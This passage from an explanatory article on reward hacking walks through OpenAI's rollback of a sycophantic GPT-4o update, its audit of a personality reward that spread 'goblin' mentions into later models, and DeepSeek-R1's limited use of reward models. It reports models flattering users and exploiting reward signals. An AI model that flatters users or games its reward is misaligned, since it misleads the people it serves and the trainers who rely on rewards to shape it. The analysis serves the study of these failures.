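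OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and gave ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week. The company has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good.

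### Where the goblins came from

The second OpenAI case did little harm, but the company traced it in more detail. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the mentions were clearly concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it.

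OpenAI had instructed the model to use playful language for this personality, which could explain part of the difference. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine outputs generated during reinforcement learning. For each task, the audit compared the scores each reward signal gave to outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and to outputs that didn't. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

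Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks attract both goblins and high scores, but the answers may still differ in other ways. A response that mentions goblins is probably more playful overall, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again, as in the editing tests of fixed reward models, would show whether the word itself raises the score, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the score difference. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21), and 21 fair coin flips would give 16 or more heads about 1% of the time.

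OpenAI refers only to a "reward signal" and doesn't say how it was built. It could be a scalar reward model, a language model with a rubric or something else, so the case isn't evidence for or against any of these designs.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI concludes that the behaviour transferred, and describes a loop that would reinforce it. Playful answers earn a higher reward, and some of them mention goblins, so the policy learns to mention goblins more often. Some of its outputs are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to use the word.

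A KL penalty offers little protection against such a loop. Suppose responses that mention goblins earn a bonus of 0.05 points at $\beta = 0.05$. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of such responses by $e \approx 2.7$. If its outputs then shape the next reference policy, the next penalty is measured from the new level, and after three rounds the odds could be about 20 times as high as at the start. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, too, carrying the policy over from one round to the next worked worst.

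GPT-5.5 provides some support for OpenAI's explanation. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI had retired the personality in March. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt as a stopgap. Training an otherwise identical model without the reward would test the explanation much better, but OpenAI hasn't published such a test.

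Mentions of goblins are easy to count. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident claims could make those claims spread in the same way, but users would not be able to spot the problem from one odd word.

### Why DeepSeek limits its reward models

DeepSeek's engineers report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that they avoided neural reward models when training their model to reason because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining reward models also takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. For mathematics, code and logic, they instead used programs to check the answer and its format. The report gives no experiment comparing the two approaches on reasoning tasks, but Cheng and colleagues' process reward model, which learned to reward empty answers, is independent evidence for the concern about reward hacking.

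DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, where no program can check the answer. To train the helpfulness model, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times in shuffled order and averaged the results. This removes the effect of position but not DeepSeek-V3's consistent biases. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers overall. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

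The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model also scored the reasoning before it. DeepSeek used early stopping, the remedy that the overoptimisation curves suggest. It introduced these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement-learning stage, because it had found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking.

The report's evidence is a run in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, falls. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness in ordinary conversation, and training on general requests might reduce programming skill even with a perfect reward.

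The released model was trained on the shorter schedule. Between the last intermediate version and the final one, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029. These gains can't be attributed to the reward models alone, because this stage also used programmatic checks and new instruction data. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may also reflect preferences shared by the language model that judges the benchmark and the different one that labelled the helpfulness data.
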